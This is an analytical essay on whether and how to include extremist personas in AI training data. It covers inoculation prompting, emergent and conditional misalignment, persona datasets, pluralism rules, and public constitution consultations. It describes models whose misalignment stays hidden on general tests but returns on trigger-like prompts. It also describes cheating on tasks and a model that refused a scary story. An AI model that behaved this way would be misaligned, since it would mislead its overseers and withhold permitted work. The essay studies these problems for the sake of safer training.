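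### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two teams published inoculation prompting, a method designed for fine-tuning. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of labelling in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and added an instruction to speak Spanish to the prompts for the Spanish half only. The trained model never answered other questions in Spanish, whereas a model trained without the instruction did so about 60 per cent of the time. This resembles a persona collection in which the developer labels only the extremists.

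Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training text less surprising. Suppose a model would give a hostile reply 1 per cent of the time by default, and 80 per cent when a prompt requests one. In a simplified case with only two possible replies, each hostile example pushes the model towards hostility in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability it already gives that reply. The request reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.20, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change its general character.

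The wording therefore has to lead the model to predict the behaviour. Prompts that only mentioned writing code did nothing to prevent the emergent misalignment caused by insecure code, while a prompt describing a malicious assistant almost eliminated it. A name can be enough if the model has already learned what it implies. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. In later training, naming Bob worked about as well as asking for Spanish, but naming Alice worked less well than asking for capitals. A biography of the baker might serve as a label if it makes his views predictable, but probably not if it only gives his occupation.

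The same team found that harmless oddity can also cause some misalignment. A model trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. The prompt about a malicious assistant reduced the problem here too, perhaps because the model had associated the strange answers with ill intent. So even the woman who thinks picking flowers is wrong might need a label, though calling her malicious would be inaccurate and could teach the model to associate her view with malice.

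*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a repugnant voice by training a small Qwen model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, selected for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five prompts that requested abuse during training made the finished model less abusive than one trained normally and then asked to be polite. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would set off a moderation system, did not. Strongly worded requests worked better than mild ones.

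The model trained this way was also less abusive when prompted to be mean. That is welcome in an assistant, but it suggests that the label hadn't simply kept the hostile voice available on request, as a novelist would want. But two of the six models in the study became more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the instruction no longer affects the model as it did at first.

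### What comes back with the label

Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation, as after dilution or later harmless training, a model can appear aligned on general tests but still be misaligned in contexts that resemble the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

A label is supposed to let prompts bring some behaviour back, so a novelist who asks for the baker should get him. But in these experiments, the behaviour that returned was broader than the researchers had trained, and included harmful advice and deception on unrelated subjects. Innocent prompts that shared a few words with the training prompt could also trigger it, and so could prompts with the opposite meaning.

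In the experiment closest to persona data, the team mixed a small number of answers in the voice of a notorious dictator with ordinary ones. After inoculation, most models rarely or never identified as the dictator when they had no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, they nearly always did, more often than models trained without inoculation. When the training prompt was worded differently, the problem appeared only with prompts very close to it, so careful wording may help a lot.

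Inoculation has worked elsewhere, which the objection has to explain. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers used it to reduce emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train its Claude models. Those models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. In smaller experiments, each of these conditions reduced conditional misalignment without eliminating it. The Anthropic researchers were also inoculating against cheating on tasks, which is less sinister than adopting a Nazi persona. Dubiński's team suspects that inoculation works less well the more strongly a model already associates a behaviour with evil. If so, extremist personas are among the cases where it works least well.

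Later work hasn't removed the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the label, but prompts that resembled the training prompt but lacked the word still raised misalignment. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt revives more of the suppressed behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produced. This internal similarity predicts how much of the behaviour returns better than similarity in wording does, so developers could use it to choose which prompts to test.

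*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines a possible remedy, training the model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is used again. This would suit a developer who never wants the behaviour, but for extremist personas it might also remove the model's ability to voice them, which the developer used a label to preserve.

### Other ways to present the same persona

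A developer can also change the form of the text, so that the model gets less practice in speaking as the baker.

| Treatment | What the model learns to write | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled first person | The baker's own words, after a label | Tests on toxic web text and Reddit replies |
| Third person | An account of what he believes and why | Rewritten web pages, tested by Maini and colleagues |
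| Paired rebuttal | His claim, followed by an answer to it | Refusals and moral lessons, tested by Maini and colleagues; rebutting a persona's opinions is a proposal |
| User's message only | The assistant's reply to him | Training on replies to difficult customers |

The third-person format has reasonable support for mildly harmful material. Maini and colleagues rated pages from 0 to 5 for harm and retold those rated 1 to 3, adding context before any sensitive idea. This reduced compliance with harmful requests. But they didn't retell pages rated 4 or 5, and the baker's call for expulsion could easily be rated that high. They also required every sentence to be safe when read alone, and a writer who followed that rule strictly would struggle to explain why the baker finds his view reasonable. The third person also doesn't fully separate a character from the assistant, since models in *Story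 Imprinting* picked up habits from characters in stories.

Another experiment suggests why the framing of a false belief matters. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took 12 facts that a Qwen model firmly believed and trained it on false versions. They generated one set of answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood, and another by describing a coherent world in which it was true. They removed these prompts before training. Training on the second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but also made the model believe the falsehoods more deeply. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the answers in any false set, so an ordinary content filter would have missed the danger.

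Neither result is attractive when the persona denies the Holocaust. A convincing story might protect the model's general behaviour but damage its knowledge of history. A third-person account should avoid this conflict, because it's true that the persona believes the myth, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test that format.

The evidence for rebuttals is less direct, because in the refusal dialogues an assistant only declines a harmful request, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. Rebutting the baker's claim that a minority threatens his town takes facts and arguments, and a weak answer could make his claim look stronger. If training covers the whole exchange, as pretraining ordinarily does, the model is also trained to write the claim.

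For a developer who doesn't need the baker's voice, the best choice is probably to have him appear only as a user and to train only on the replies, which mostly avoids that practice. A developer who does need his voice, for novelists or for testing, could train a separate model on his texts, so the assistant wouldn't depend on a label to keep his voice out of its replies.

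## Three rules for what to exclude: reasonableness, a fixed floor, or nothing

A developer who labels extremist personas still has to decide which views need a label and whether to leave any out. The developer could exclude unreasonable views, views that break a fixed set of standards, or nothing. Supporters of these rules often have different concerns, as some want to limit what a model says or the goals it pursues, while others want to preserve its knowledge.

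### What counts as a reasonable answer

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Under Overton pluralism, it presents every reasonable answer to a question that has no single correct one. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window contains every answer y that belongs with it in R, the set of reasonable answers:

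W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add further restrictions, but the definition's only example is safety. It doesn't mention hatred or basic rights, so a hateful view with enough supporters counts as reasonable unless developers add a rule against it.

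Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then either polling people on which answers are reasonable or keeping those with a minimum level of support. A developer could then measure a model's precision (the share of its answers that are in the window) and its recall (the share of the window it covers). Endorsing the baker's wish to drive out a minority would lower the model's precision, and leaving out an unfashionable but reasonable view would lower its recall.

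A rule that excludes views below a minimum level of support relies on polls, and careless answers could lift a view held by 1 per cent of people over a 3 per cent threshold.

Under steerable pluralism, a model adopts whatever perspective the user requests. Sorensen and colleagues would let developers rule out hate speech here, though they admit that choosing what to disallow can be as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable.

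Distributional pluralism, in which a model mirrors the views of a chosen population, does not itself exclude any views, but Sorensen and colleagues suggest applying the window of reasonable answers to it. If that removed a hateful view held by 8 per cent of people, the shares of the other views would have to increase, and a view held by 46 per cent of people would make up 50 per cent of the model's answers.

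All these limits apply to a model's answers, not to its training data. A model may even need to learn the baker's view well to keep it out of its answers.

### A floor under pluralism

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that researchers treat such limits as secondary when they should come first. They propose a "non-negotiable floor" with four parts:

- Competence means solving the user's actual problem, judged by results and not by whether the user liked the answer.
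- Accuracy means being right about facts.
- Honesty means not saying anything the model's own probabilities indicate is false or misleading, and not leaving things out strategically to win approval.
- Lawfulness means not helping people to undermine predictable, impersonal rules, for example by paying bribes or fabricating evidence.

Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If it can't help without breaking a limit, it should refuse.

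Kazeev and Phan welcome pluralism above the floor. They think a model should adapt to local customs and present a range of views on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation. They call a disagreement legitimate if no external benchmark makes one side clearly correct and a model could adopt either side without going below the floor.

Proponents of a fixed floor expect critics to call it a product of Western thought, and they accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition. They reply that each part of the floor can be tested by something other than popularity. A developer can check accuracy against the facts and competence against outcomes, whereas a survey of attitudes to bribery only measures how many people tolerate it.

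### Repugnant views with many supporters

Kazeev and Phan's main evidence against unlimited pluralism is that many views they reject are common. They cite an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. If that share still holds, that is roughly 1.7 billion people. Corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, although the World Health Organization links it to developmental and mental harm.

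They also estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find majorities rejecting homosexuality. That figure seems to count whole national populations, including people who disagree with the majority, but the majorities alone would still total over a billion. Their other examples include acceptance of wife-beating in some circumstances, support for caste segregation in India, and support in several Muslim-majority countries for punishing people who leave Islam, including by death. Pew, the source for the last example, asked about the death penalty only among Muslims who wanted sharia to be the law of the land, so support among all Muslims is lower.

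The evidence on corruption is weaker. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, and 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribes or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But people can say this while hating the practice. Whether they think bribery is justifiable is a better measure of approval, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon called taking a bribe at work "never justifiable".

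Even with these qualifications, the figures show that repugnant views can be common. Density matching won't exclude the common ones, though support coverage may reduce their share. If 30 per cent of people hold a view that occupies one of five equal bands, support coverage reduces it to 20 per cent of the sample.

### Hatred without a false claim

The fixed floor also fails to exclude some repugnant views. For example, a retired clerk might despise an ethnic group while admitting that its members behave no worse than anyone else. She says she just doesn't want them nearby. She breaks no law and votes for a party that promises to keep them out of her district.

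None of the four parts clearly excludes her view. She makes no factual claim that a model could check, she is sincere, and she isn't asking anyone to bend the rules. Competence doesn't help exclude it either, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success and treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate disagreement.

Her contempt seems to pass Kazeev and Phan's test for legitimate disagreements, since there is no external benchmark for refuting a dislike. They say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, yet they give misogyny as an example of what the floor should exclude.

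They could reply that the rule of law requires impersonal treatment, which her party's policy would deny. But they define the rule of law by how predictably and uniformly officials apply rules, not by what the rules contain, and officials can apply a discriminatory statute predictably. They could also argue that favouring one's own group harms societies in the long run, which is a large part of their case against copying popular values. But that is a claim about outcomes, and somebody still has to decide which outcomes matter.

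Kazeev and Phan also say that a model needn't fulfil every lawful request and that separate safety limits on harmful answers remain. Those limits could exclude the clerk's view, but the floor itself does not. A fifth requirement, such as respect for everyone's equal basic rights, would exclude it more openly, but would also be the kind of substantive moral commitment that external benchmarks were supposed to make unnecessary.

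### Mill's case for hearing everyone

The classic case against excluding any opinion comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). He gives four reasons:

1. The suppressed opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes that they can't be wrong.
2. Even a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth. Mill thought Rousseau more mistaken than his contemporaries, but right about the artificiality of their society.
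3. People who never hear a true belief challenged hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.
4. Eventually they forget what the belief means, and it stops affecting how they live.

Mill considers the objection that governments have to act on uncertain judgements all the time, for instance when they impose taxes or go to war. He replies that we may act on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but that we lose this justification if we forbid the attempts.

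He was writing about silencing people, and deleting a persona doesn't silence anyone. The first two reasons therefore apply less directly to training data, though they would matter more if most people got their arguments from a few similar models.

The third reason applies well. Mill writes that someone who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". An assistant that has never processed the baker's best arguments will struggle to answer them or to explain to a student why they attract people. Mill adds that if an important truth has no opponents, we should invent some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. A persona could be such an opponent, but not if the model writes him as a caricature.

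Mill also discusses an arrangement much like training a separate, restricted model on extremist texts. The Catholic Church allowed trusted clergy to read heretical books in order to answer them, while ordinary believers needed special permission. Mill accepts that this helped the clergy but objects that it denied everyone else the same understanding. A developer could reply that ordinary users can still ask the assistant what extremists believe, if it has learned accurate descriptions of their views.

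### The example of abolitionism

The history of slavery supports Mill's first reason. In 1688, a few settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. Their fellow Quakers set it aside, and the main Quaker body in Philadelphia didn't forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives automatically shelved petitions against slavery.

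A poll of colonists in 1688 would probably have placed abolition outside the window of reasonable answers. The protesters would then have needed to meet the other condition, suggestive evidence, and it is unclear what counts as evidence for a moral view. Kazeev and Phan's floor would have allowed a peaceful petition. It is less clear whether it would have allowed a model to help someone hide a fugitive. They say that lawfulness doesn't mean obeying every statute, but also that a model shouldn't help people evade legitimate adjudication.

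The example shows that excluding fringe views can be a serious mistake, but it doesn't show how often. We remember the abolitionists because they won, and nobody has a complete list of the fringe moral views of 1688, so we can't calculate what share of them later generations adopted.

Abolitionists also wanted to extend basic rights, whereas most of the personas at issue here want to remove them. A rule against views that deny people basic rights would have kept the abolitionists and excluded the slaveholders, however many people held each view. But many slaveholders denied that the people they enslaved had such rights, and a developer who shared that assumption could have applied the rule without noticing anything wrong.

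### Denying a view any weight

Two other thinkers explain how we can refuse to act on a view without suppressing it. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi argues that ethics should count people's informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. If a patient with pneumonia asks for an ineffective drug because he thinks it is the best one, his informed preference is for the drug that works.

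This would change some hateful preferences. If the baker wants a minority gone only because he believes false stories about its crimes, his informed preference may be to leave its members alone. It wouldn't change the clerk's, since she has no false belief to correct. Harsanyi addressed cases like hers in an earlier essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), where he argued that a calculation of the common good should leave out preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. People who have such preferences still belong to the moral community, and all their other preferences count.

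Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, asks instead what citizens can justify to one another. He calls citizens reasonable if they see each other as free and equal and are prepared to offer fair terms of cooperation and keep to them when others do. They must also think that others could reasonably accept those terms freely, without being dominated or manipulated. This standard doesn't depend on how popular a view is, so a view within Sorensen and colleagues' window can still be unreasonable for Rawls.

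Rawls's example is religious liberty. The theologian Michael Servetus, burned for heresy in Geneva in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept that reason as a free and equal citizen. Rawls rejects slavery and denying women the vote on the same grounds.

*The place of unreasonable people beyond Rawls* (Sala, 2013) explains that Rawls would generally tolerate unreasonable people unless they threatened unity and stability. He applies public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office, and explicitly not to the media or to ordinary discussion in society. His argument therefore gives no reason to keep unreasonable views out of an assistant that resembles a library or a newspaper, but it applies fully to one that a government uses to decide who receives housing.

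Some of his followers would go further. Pennanen's *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* reports that the philosopher Jonathan Quong would let a state with compelling reasons restrict the spread of unreasonable ideas before they become an emergency. Pennanen answers with an example from Matt Sleat. When we decide how to divide a cake fairly, we can ignore the person who wants all of it, but that doesn't by itself explain why we may coerce him. Similarly, a developer with good reason to ignore the baker's ratings still needs a separate reason to delete every account of what the baker thinks.

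### Knowing a view without serving it

The difference between weight and knowledge is clearest when personas act as raters. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" of raters whose scores a developer combines with a formula:

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is one rater's score, n is the number of raters, and α determines how much extra weight the formula gives to the least satisfied raters. When α is 0, the result is the ordinary average, and as α grows, it approaches the lowest score.

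Suppose a landlord asks whether to rent to a family from the minority that the baker hates. One answer is that he should treat the family like any other applicant. Nine ordinary raters give it 0.9 and the baker gives it 0.1. The other answer is evasive, and the nine give it 0.5 and the baker gives it 0.4.

| α | Fair answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
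| No limit (lowest score only) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The baker hardly affects an ordinary average, but when α is 3 or more, his hostility makes the evasive answer win, even though nine of the ten raters strongly prefer the other answer. A developer who favours the least satisfied rater in order to protect minorities could therefore give an extremist a near-veto.

If the developer follows Harsanyi and ignores the baker's score on this question, the fair answer wins by 0.9 to 0.5 whatever the value of α. The baker's scores on bread recipes can still count, and the model can still learn from a description of his beliefs why he would have objected.

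In a language model, though, knowledge and aims aren't fully separate. Mill wanted people to hear each argument from someone who "actually" believes it. For a model, that would mean training on the baker's own words, the format most likely to affect the assistant persona. People can usually read a fanatic's pamphlet without becoming fanatics, but models have picked up attitudes from characters they were only writing about. Mill's argument therefore supports including the baker's reasons, preferably in a third-person account, more than it supports including his own words.

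### Four personas under three rules

The rules give different results for four personas: an advocate of racial violence, a parent who favours corporal punishment, someone who peacefully campaigns for legal penalties for apostasy (abandoning a religion), and a philosopher who thinks human extinction would be good because it would end all suffering. The table applies the first two rules to what a model may endorse or offer as an acceptable answer, and the last rule to what it may learn.

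| Persona | Reasonable answers only | The floor as written | Nothing excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate of racial violence | Out: little support, and unsafe | Out: the violence is unlawful | The model learns how such people justify violence |
| Parent who favours corporal punishment | In where many people agree | Out as advice on what is good for children; unclear as a claim about parents' rights | It learns why parents believe in it |
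| Supporter of apostasy penalties | In where many people agree, unless the developer adds a restriction | Probably in | It learns the religious and political reasons |
| Philosopher who favours extinction | Out by numbers; perhaps in if an argument counts as evidence | In | It learns the argument from suffering |

The advocate of racial violence is the easy case. Harsanyi would ignore his hostile preferences, and Rawls would call his view unreasonable. Even Mill, later in *On Liberty*, allows the authorities to punish someone who stirs up an angry mob. The only open question is whether a model should understand him, and a moderation tool clearly has to understand him.

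Under the first rule, whether the parent's view is included depends on whose opinions the developer surveys. Her view would fall within the window worldwide, but probably not in Sweden, which banned corporal punishment in 1979. The floor handles her better, because much of her view is a factual claim about what helps children, and a model can tell her what the evidence shows. Harsanyi would reach a similar result without treating her as malicious. She wants her child to do well, so if she were better informed, she might prefer a different method.

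The rules disagree most about the supporter of apostasy penalties. If only numbers counted, his view would fall within the window in several countries. Kazeev and Phan clearly want a model to reject it, but their floor has the same problem with him as with the clerk, because he may make no checkable claim and he wants a published law that courts would apply predictably. If the supporter sincerely hopes to save souls, Harsanyi's exclusion of malice may not apply either. Rawls gives the clearest reason to deny the view any weight, since nobody could expect the people it would punish to accept the law as free and equal citizens. But the supporter may not accept freedom and equality as the terms of the discussion, and Rawls's reason persuades only people who already do.

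The philosopher is the reverse case. Hardly anyone agrees with him, so a popularity test excludes him first, although he may be gentle and wish nobody harm. The floor admits him because he is sincere, breaks no law and can state his facts correctly. Harsanyi would count his preference because it isn't malicious, and would rely on billions of people's wish to live to outweigh it. Rawls could accept him as a reasonable citizen as long as he only argues. Yet of the four views, his might be the most dangerous for a powerful AI system to adopt as a goal. None of these rules covers what would happen if a capable system acted on a view, so a developer choosing raters would have to consider that separately.

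A developer could reasonably use all four personas as simulated users and as sources of viewpoints for a model to describe. The parent could also rate any answers except advice on discipline, and the campaigner any except those about religious freedom. The philosopher could rate answers about ethics for clarity and rigour, but not for whether they value human survival.

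## Who has drawn the line so far: dataset builders and public consultations

The people who build persona collections have so far done most of the work of applying these rules to actual datasets. They choose a source for the personas, a model to fill in the details and a check for errors. Each choice affects whether someone like the baker can appear, though many of these choices don't look like decisions about extremism. Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted the public about how a model should behave, but not about what should go into its training data.

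### Personas from web pages and census records

Tencent AI Lab built the billion personas of Persona Hub from web data. Such a collection can include hateful personas drawn from hateful pages, unless the builders or their model leave them out. Later users also narrow the collection. Dash and colleagues cut 200,000 of the personas, the size of a public release listed in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), to several thousand. Such cuts can unintentionally remove rare views. If one persona in a thousand were an extremist, a random sample of 200,000 would include about 200 extremists, and a random sample of 3,000 would include about three.

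For its *Nemotron-Personas* collection, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) instead drew on US census data and academic research on names and personality traits. It produced the personas with a statistical model, an open language model (GPT-OSS-120B), and a set of automatic validators. The census has no question about whom people hate, so a hateful conviction would probably have to come from the language model. The family of datasets now has about 53 million personas from seven countries, and NVIDIA uses them heavily in training its own Nemotron models (Meyer and Corneil, *Designing Nemotron-Personas*). Any views missing from the personas may therefore be missing from that part of the training data too.

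Better statistics won't easily fill this gap. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that real-world data is too fragmented to reconstruct whole people from it. A census may record a man's occupation and a poll may record another man's support for political violence, but a developer who combines them has to guess how occupation and support for violence are related.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did include convictions in *PERSONA*. They took anonymous records of Americans from a census survey and had GPT-4 discard inconsistent profiles, about 8.5 per cent of the total. They then added core values from a list they compiled by hand, and GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts. The 1,586 finished personas have an ideology, political views and a religion. The paper prints two examples, a retired liberal who gardens and a ten-year-old who believes in "fairness and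 kindness".

Castricato and colleagues don't discuss hateful views or give a rule for them. In practice, GPT-4 and the people who compiled the list of values decided whether personas could hold such views, since a persona can't have a core value that isn't on the list.

Consistency checks can also exclude people by accident. A check should reject a child with a large salary, but a language model doing the checking might also reject a devoted nurse who supports political violence, although such a nurse could exist. *MatrAIx* (2026), a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, uses explicit rules about which attributes are compatible. If builders publish such rules, outsiders can examine them more easily than a language model's judgments of plausibility.

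### GPT-4's idea of what a persona wants

PERSONA also contains 317,200 preferences, 200 for each persona. The questions came from real conversations with chatbots, and the researchers used GPT-4 to remove those that weren't controversial enough to divide people. GPT-4 first answered each question without knowing who was asking. It then received a persona's profile and rewrote its answer to suit that person. The dataset records that the persona prefers the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96 per cent of the time.

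If the baker were one of these personas, his preferred answer on immigration could be no more hostile than what GPT-4 would write. The dataset might record that he wants a slightly sterner version of a polite answer, when he actually wants a minority driven out. The model's refusals would set the line without anyone having chosen it. That line could also differ between models, since *PersonaHate* found that some give far fewer usable answers than others.

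Castricato and colleagues checked the preferences by asking 80 participants to imitate 20 of the personas, and found substantial agreement with GPT-4. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, most values were between 0.6 and 0.8. But the participants were imitating the personas too, so the result shows that people and GPT-4 imagine these characters similarly, and they might both be wrong about extremists in the same way.

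### Real raters who choose from what a model offers

The raters in Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, are real people rather than invented personas. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Some of these people presumably hold repugnant views, as in any large sample, but they can express a view only if one of the answers they are shown reflects it.

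The researchers had found that models' usual answers are too similar. They showed 15,000 people sets of answers that leaned towards different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and compared their choices with the answers of 21 models. Almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular reasoning and individual autonomy, a combination that matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same question, only 15 per cent of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. The researchers used this method for the dataset.

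Traditional values aren't hateful, but the same thing would happen with hateful ones. If none of the four answers supports driving out a minority, no rater can choose that position. The range of answers depends on what the model treats as "diverse values", just as Gemini set how far each axis extended for the Persona Generators.

This may be a sensible limit when people act as raters. It roughly follows Harsanyi's proposal, because people with hateful views still take part but can't reward hatred. It is a poor limit for a developer who wants to know how common such preferences are. That developer could offer a wider range of answers and use the results only for measurement, without training a model to satisfy the preferences recorded.

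### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked ordinary Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to choose between possible answers during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The organizers recruited 1,002 adults who reflected the US population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this condition had attracted more spam.

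The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, including that the AI should not say racist or sexist things and that it should protect free speech even when content is offensive. After casting at least 30 votes, participants could add their own statements, and they submitted 1,127.

Moderators then cut these to 275. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant, hateful, offensive, or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For example, they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 850 removed statements were hateful.

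Removing hateful statements before the vote spared participants from reading abuse, some of which might have been aimed at them. But the organisers, not the public, then decided which statements to reject as hateful. This step probably changed the final list little, because a statement needed broad support to be included. Still, a statement that a moderator finds offensive may be an ordinary religious opinion to many participants, and a vote would have shown how many agreed with it.

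The public's constitution has 75 principles. Several concern hatred, including one to choose the answer that "least encourages hatred or bigotry" and another against hate speech and harmful ideologies. Anthropic's own constitution at the time also discouraged hateful and racist answers, but it had no equivalent of the public's principle to choose the answer that "least promotes extreme beliefs". It did call for respect for freedom of thought, opinion and expression.

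The rule against extreme beliefs is much broader than a rule against hatred. It would count against the woman who thinks picking flowers is wrong, and would have counted against the abolitionists of 1688. A representative sample of the public therefore chose a rule that counts against rare views, whether or not they threaten anyone.

Such rules can also affect fiction. The public had asked for the "least scary" answers, and the model trained on the public's constitution declined to tell a scary story about death, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. A rule against promoting extreme beliefs could similarly make a model reluctant to write a convincing extremist for a novelist or for someone building a persona dataset.

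The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. But asking more people for principles did not make the model express a wider range of opinions. Its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, probably because it declined to answer more often.

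### How eight voters can block a statement

To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted. For each group, it estimates the probability that a random member would agree with a statement, and it multiplies these estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

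The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. A group that hasn't voted gets an estimate of one half. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the formula prevents a "tyranny of the majority", because even a small group that is united against a statement can keep the statement's score low.

Suppose people vote on a principle that an AI should treat every ethnic group equally. Two large opinion groups have 98 voters each, and 89 in each group agree. Each group's estimate is 90/100, or 0.9. Eight extremists also vote, and all disagree. If Polis treats them as a group, their estimate is 1/10, or 0.1.

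| How Polis groups the voters | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The two large groups, without the extremists | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The extremists form a third group | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.081 |
| The extremists belong to one of the large groups | 0.83 × 0.9 | 0.75 |

When the eight extremists take part, 87 per cent of all voters agree with the principle, regardless of how Polis groups the voters. But the score is nine times higher when the extremists belong to a larger group than when they form their own. The lowest score that earned a place in the constitution in the 2023 consultation was about 0.72, so the principle would have passed if the extremists were in a larger group, but not if they were in their own.

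The extremists gain a veto but not the power to pass anything. If they propose that newcomers should have no rights, and the estimate is 0.9 for their own group but 0.05 for each of the others, the score is only about 0.002.

A developer could prevent the veto by merging very small groups into larger ones, but this could also silence the people the formula should protect. The eight voters could instead belong to the minority that the baker hates, and they could be objecting to a principle that an AI should respect local customs about who may live where. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so somebody has to judge in another way whether a group is made up of bigots or their victims.

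Huang and colleagues' analysis produced only two opinion groups. A few extremists among 1,002 people would almost certainly have been placed in one of them and had very little influence, as would any other minority that small.

The researchers also chose the cutoff of about 0.72. They counted 95 different ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. If the constitution had contained fewer ideas, the cutoff would have been higher. A statement that both groups supported equally needed agreement from about 85 per cent of each.

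Remesh, a platform the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually starts with groups that the organisers name, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. The organisers therefore decide openly who counts as a group, but if they named a group of extremists, that group would have as strong a veto as any other.

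Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, argue that no single division into groups is good enough. They use each of the other statements to divide the voters into those who approve of it and those who don't, then average how well a proposal bridges these divisions. The eight extremists would reduce the average mainly through statements that set them apart from everyone else. With only one such statement among 50, they would have little influence. But they could gain more influence by submitting many hateful statements that nobody else supports, so moderation would still affect the result.

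The same problem would arise if a developer replaced the voters with personas. Eight extremists among 204 people might end up in a larger group. If the developer samples for support coverage and a fifth of the personas are extremists, Polis is much more likely to put them in a separate group, which could then veto a principle of equal treatment. A developer who uses personas to choose principles should therefore restore the population's proportions before forming the groups.

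### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different kind of consultation. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible model answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

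People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated at what OpenAI calls speech boundaries, such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Extremist personas raise similar questions, so the high average is weak evidence that the public shares OpenAI's view of them. The result also depends on how the ranking model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI admits that readers could interpret the rule that a model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" in many ways.

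Participants couldn't propose new answers, whereas people on Polis can propose new statements. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated answers that it thought covered a realistic range of opinions. It therefore didn't have to moderate hateful proposals, but participants could never vote for a view that OpenAI considered unrealistic. In a follow-up, OpenAI analysed how participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. Participants could also write their own criteria, but no other participant saw these. An extremist could therefore ask for hateful answers without offending other participants, but OpenAI wouldn't learn how many of them agreed.

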